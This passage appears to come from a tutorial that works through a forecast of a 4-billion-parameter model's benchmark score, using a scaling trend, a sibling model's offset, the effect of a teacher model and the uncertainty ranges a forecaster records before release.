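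The reference trend has k = 1.5 and m = 23.6, so the logit of the predicted score is 1.5 × (23.46 − 23.6) = −0.21, which corresponds to a score of 45%. The company's previous model, with 2 billion parameters and 8 trillion training tokens, scored 38%, compared with the trend's prediction of 28%. With the standard deviations from the earlier example, this 10-point lead gives an expected offset of 8.4 points for the new model, which raises its forecast from 45% to 53%.

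Uncertainty about tokens adds a standard deviation of 3.3 points. Combined with the 4.1 points from partial pooling, the total standard deviation is √(4.1² + 3.3²) ≈ 5.3 points, which gives a 95% range of 43% to 64%.

The forecaster records the following before the release.

| Entry | Recorded value |
|---|---|
| Target | instruction-tuned model, standard prompt, one attempt per question |
| Reference trend | recent instruction-tuned models, with an offset for each family; k = 1.5, m = 23.6 |
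| Variation | 7 points between families and 3 within them, checked by leaving out whole families |
| Planned training | 4 billion parameters, 8 to 18 trillion tokens |
| Known sibling | 10 points above the trend on the public test, 6 points above it on new questions |
| Teacher | the same 30-billion-parameter model that taught the sibling |
| Forecast for the public test | 53%, with a range of 43% to 64% |
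| Forecast for new questions | 50%, with a range of 39% to 60% |

The forecast for new questions uses the sibling's smaller lead of 6 points, which gives an expected offset of 5.1. It assumes that the reference models do equally well on old and new questions.

If the company can no longer use its teacher, the offset is no longer a good guide. A teacher equivalent to doubling the student's compute would add about 11 points at this part of the curve, more than the sibling's whole lead. In that case, the forecast should return to the trend's 45%, with a range of 28% to 61%. The same range applies to a developer with no earlier models.

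The sibling's lead is equivalent to a multiplier of 2, but running a 30-billion-parameter teacher for a 2-billion-parameter student takes five times as much compute as training the student. Counting that compute lowers the multiplier to 1/3. If the company also planned to train a frontier model with 10²⁶ FLOP and no stronger teacher, the forecaster would use 10²⁶ FLOP in the trend, without a multiplier.

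Suppose the new model then scores 57%, and the company confirms that it used 12 trillion tokens. The model's lead over the trend is 12 points, and the expected offset for the family's third model rises to 10.2 points. If the company instead reveals that it used 18 trillion tokens, the trend would have predicted 51%, so the lead is only 6 points and the expected offset falls to 7.2 points.
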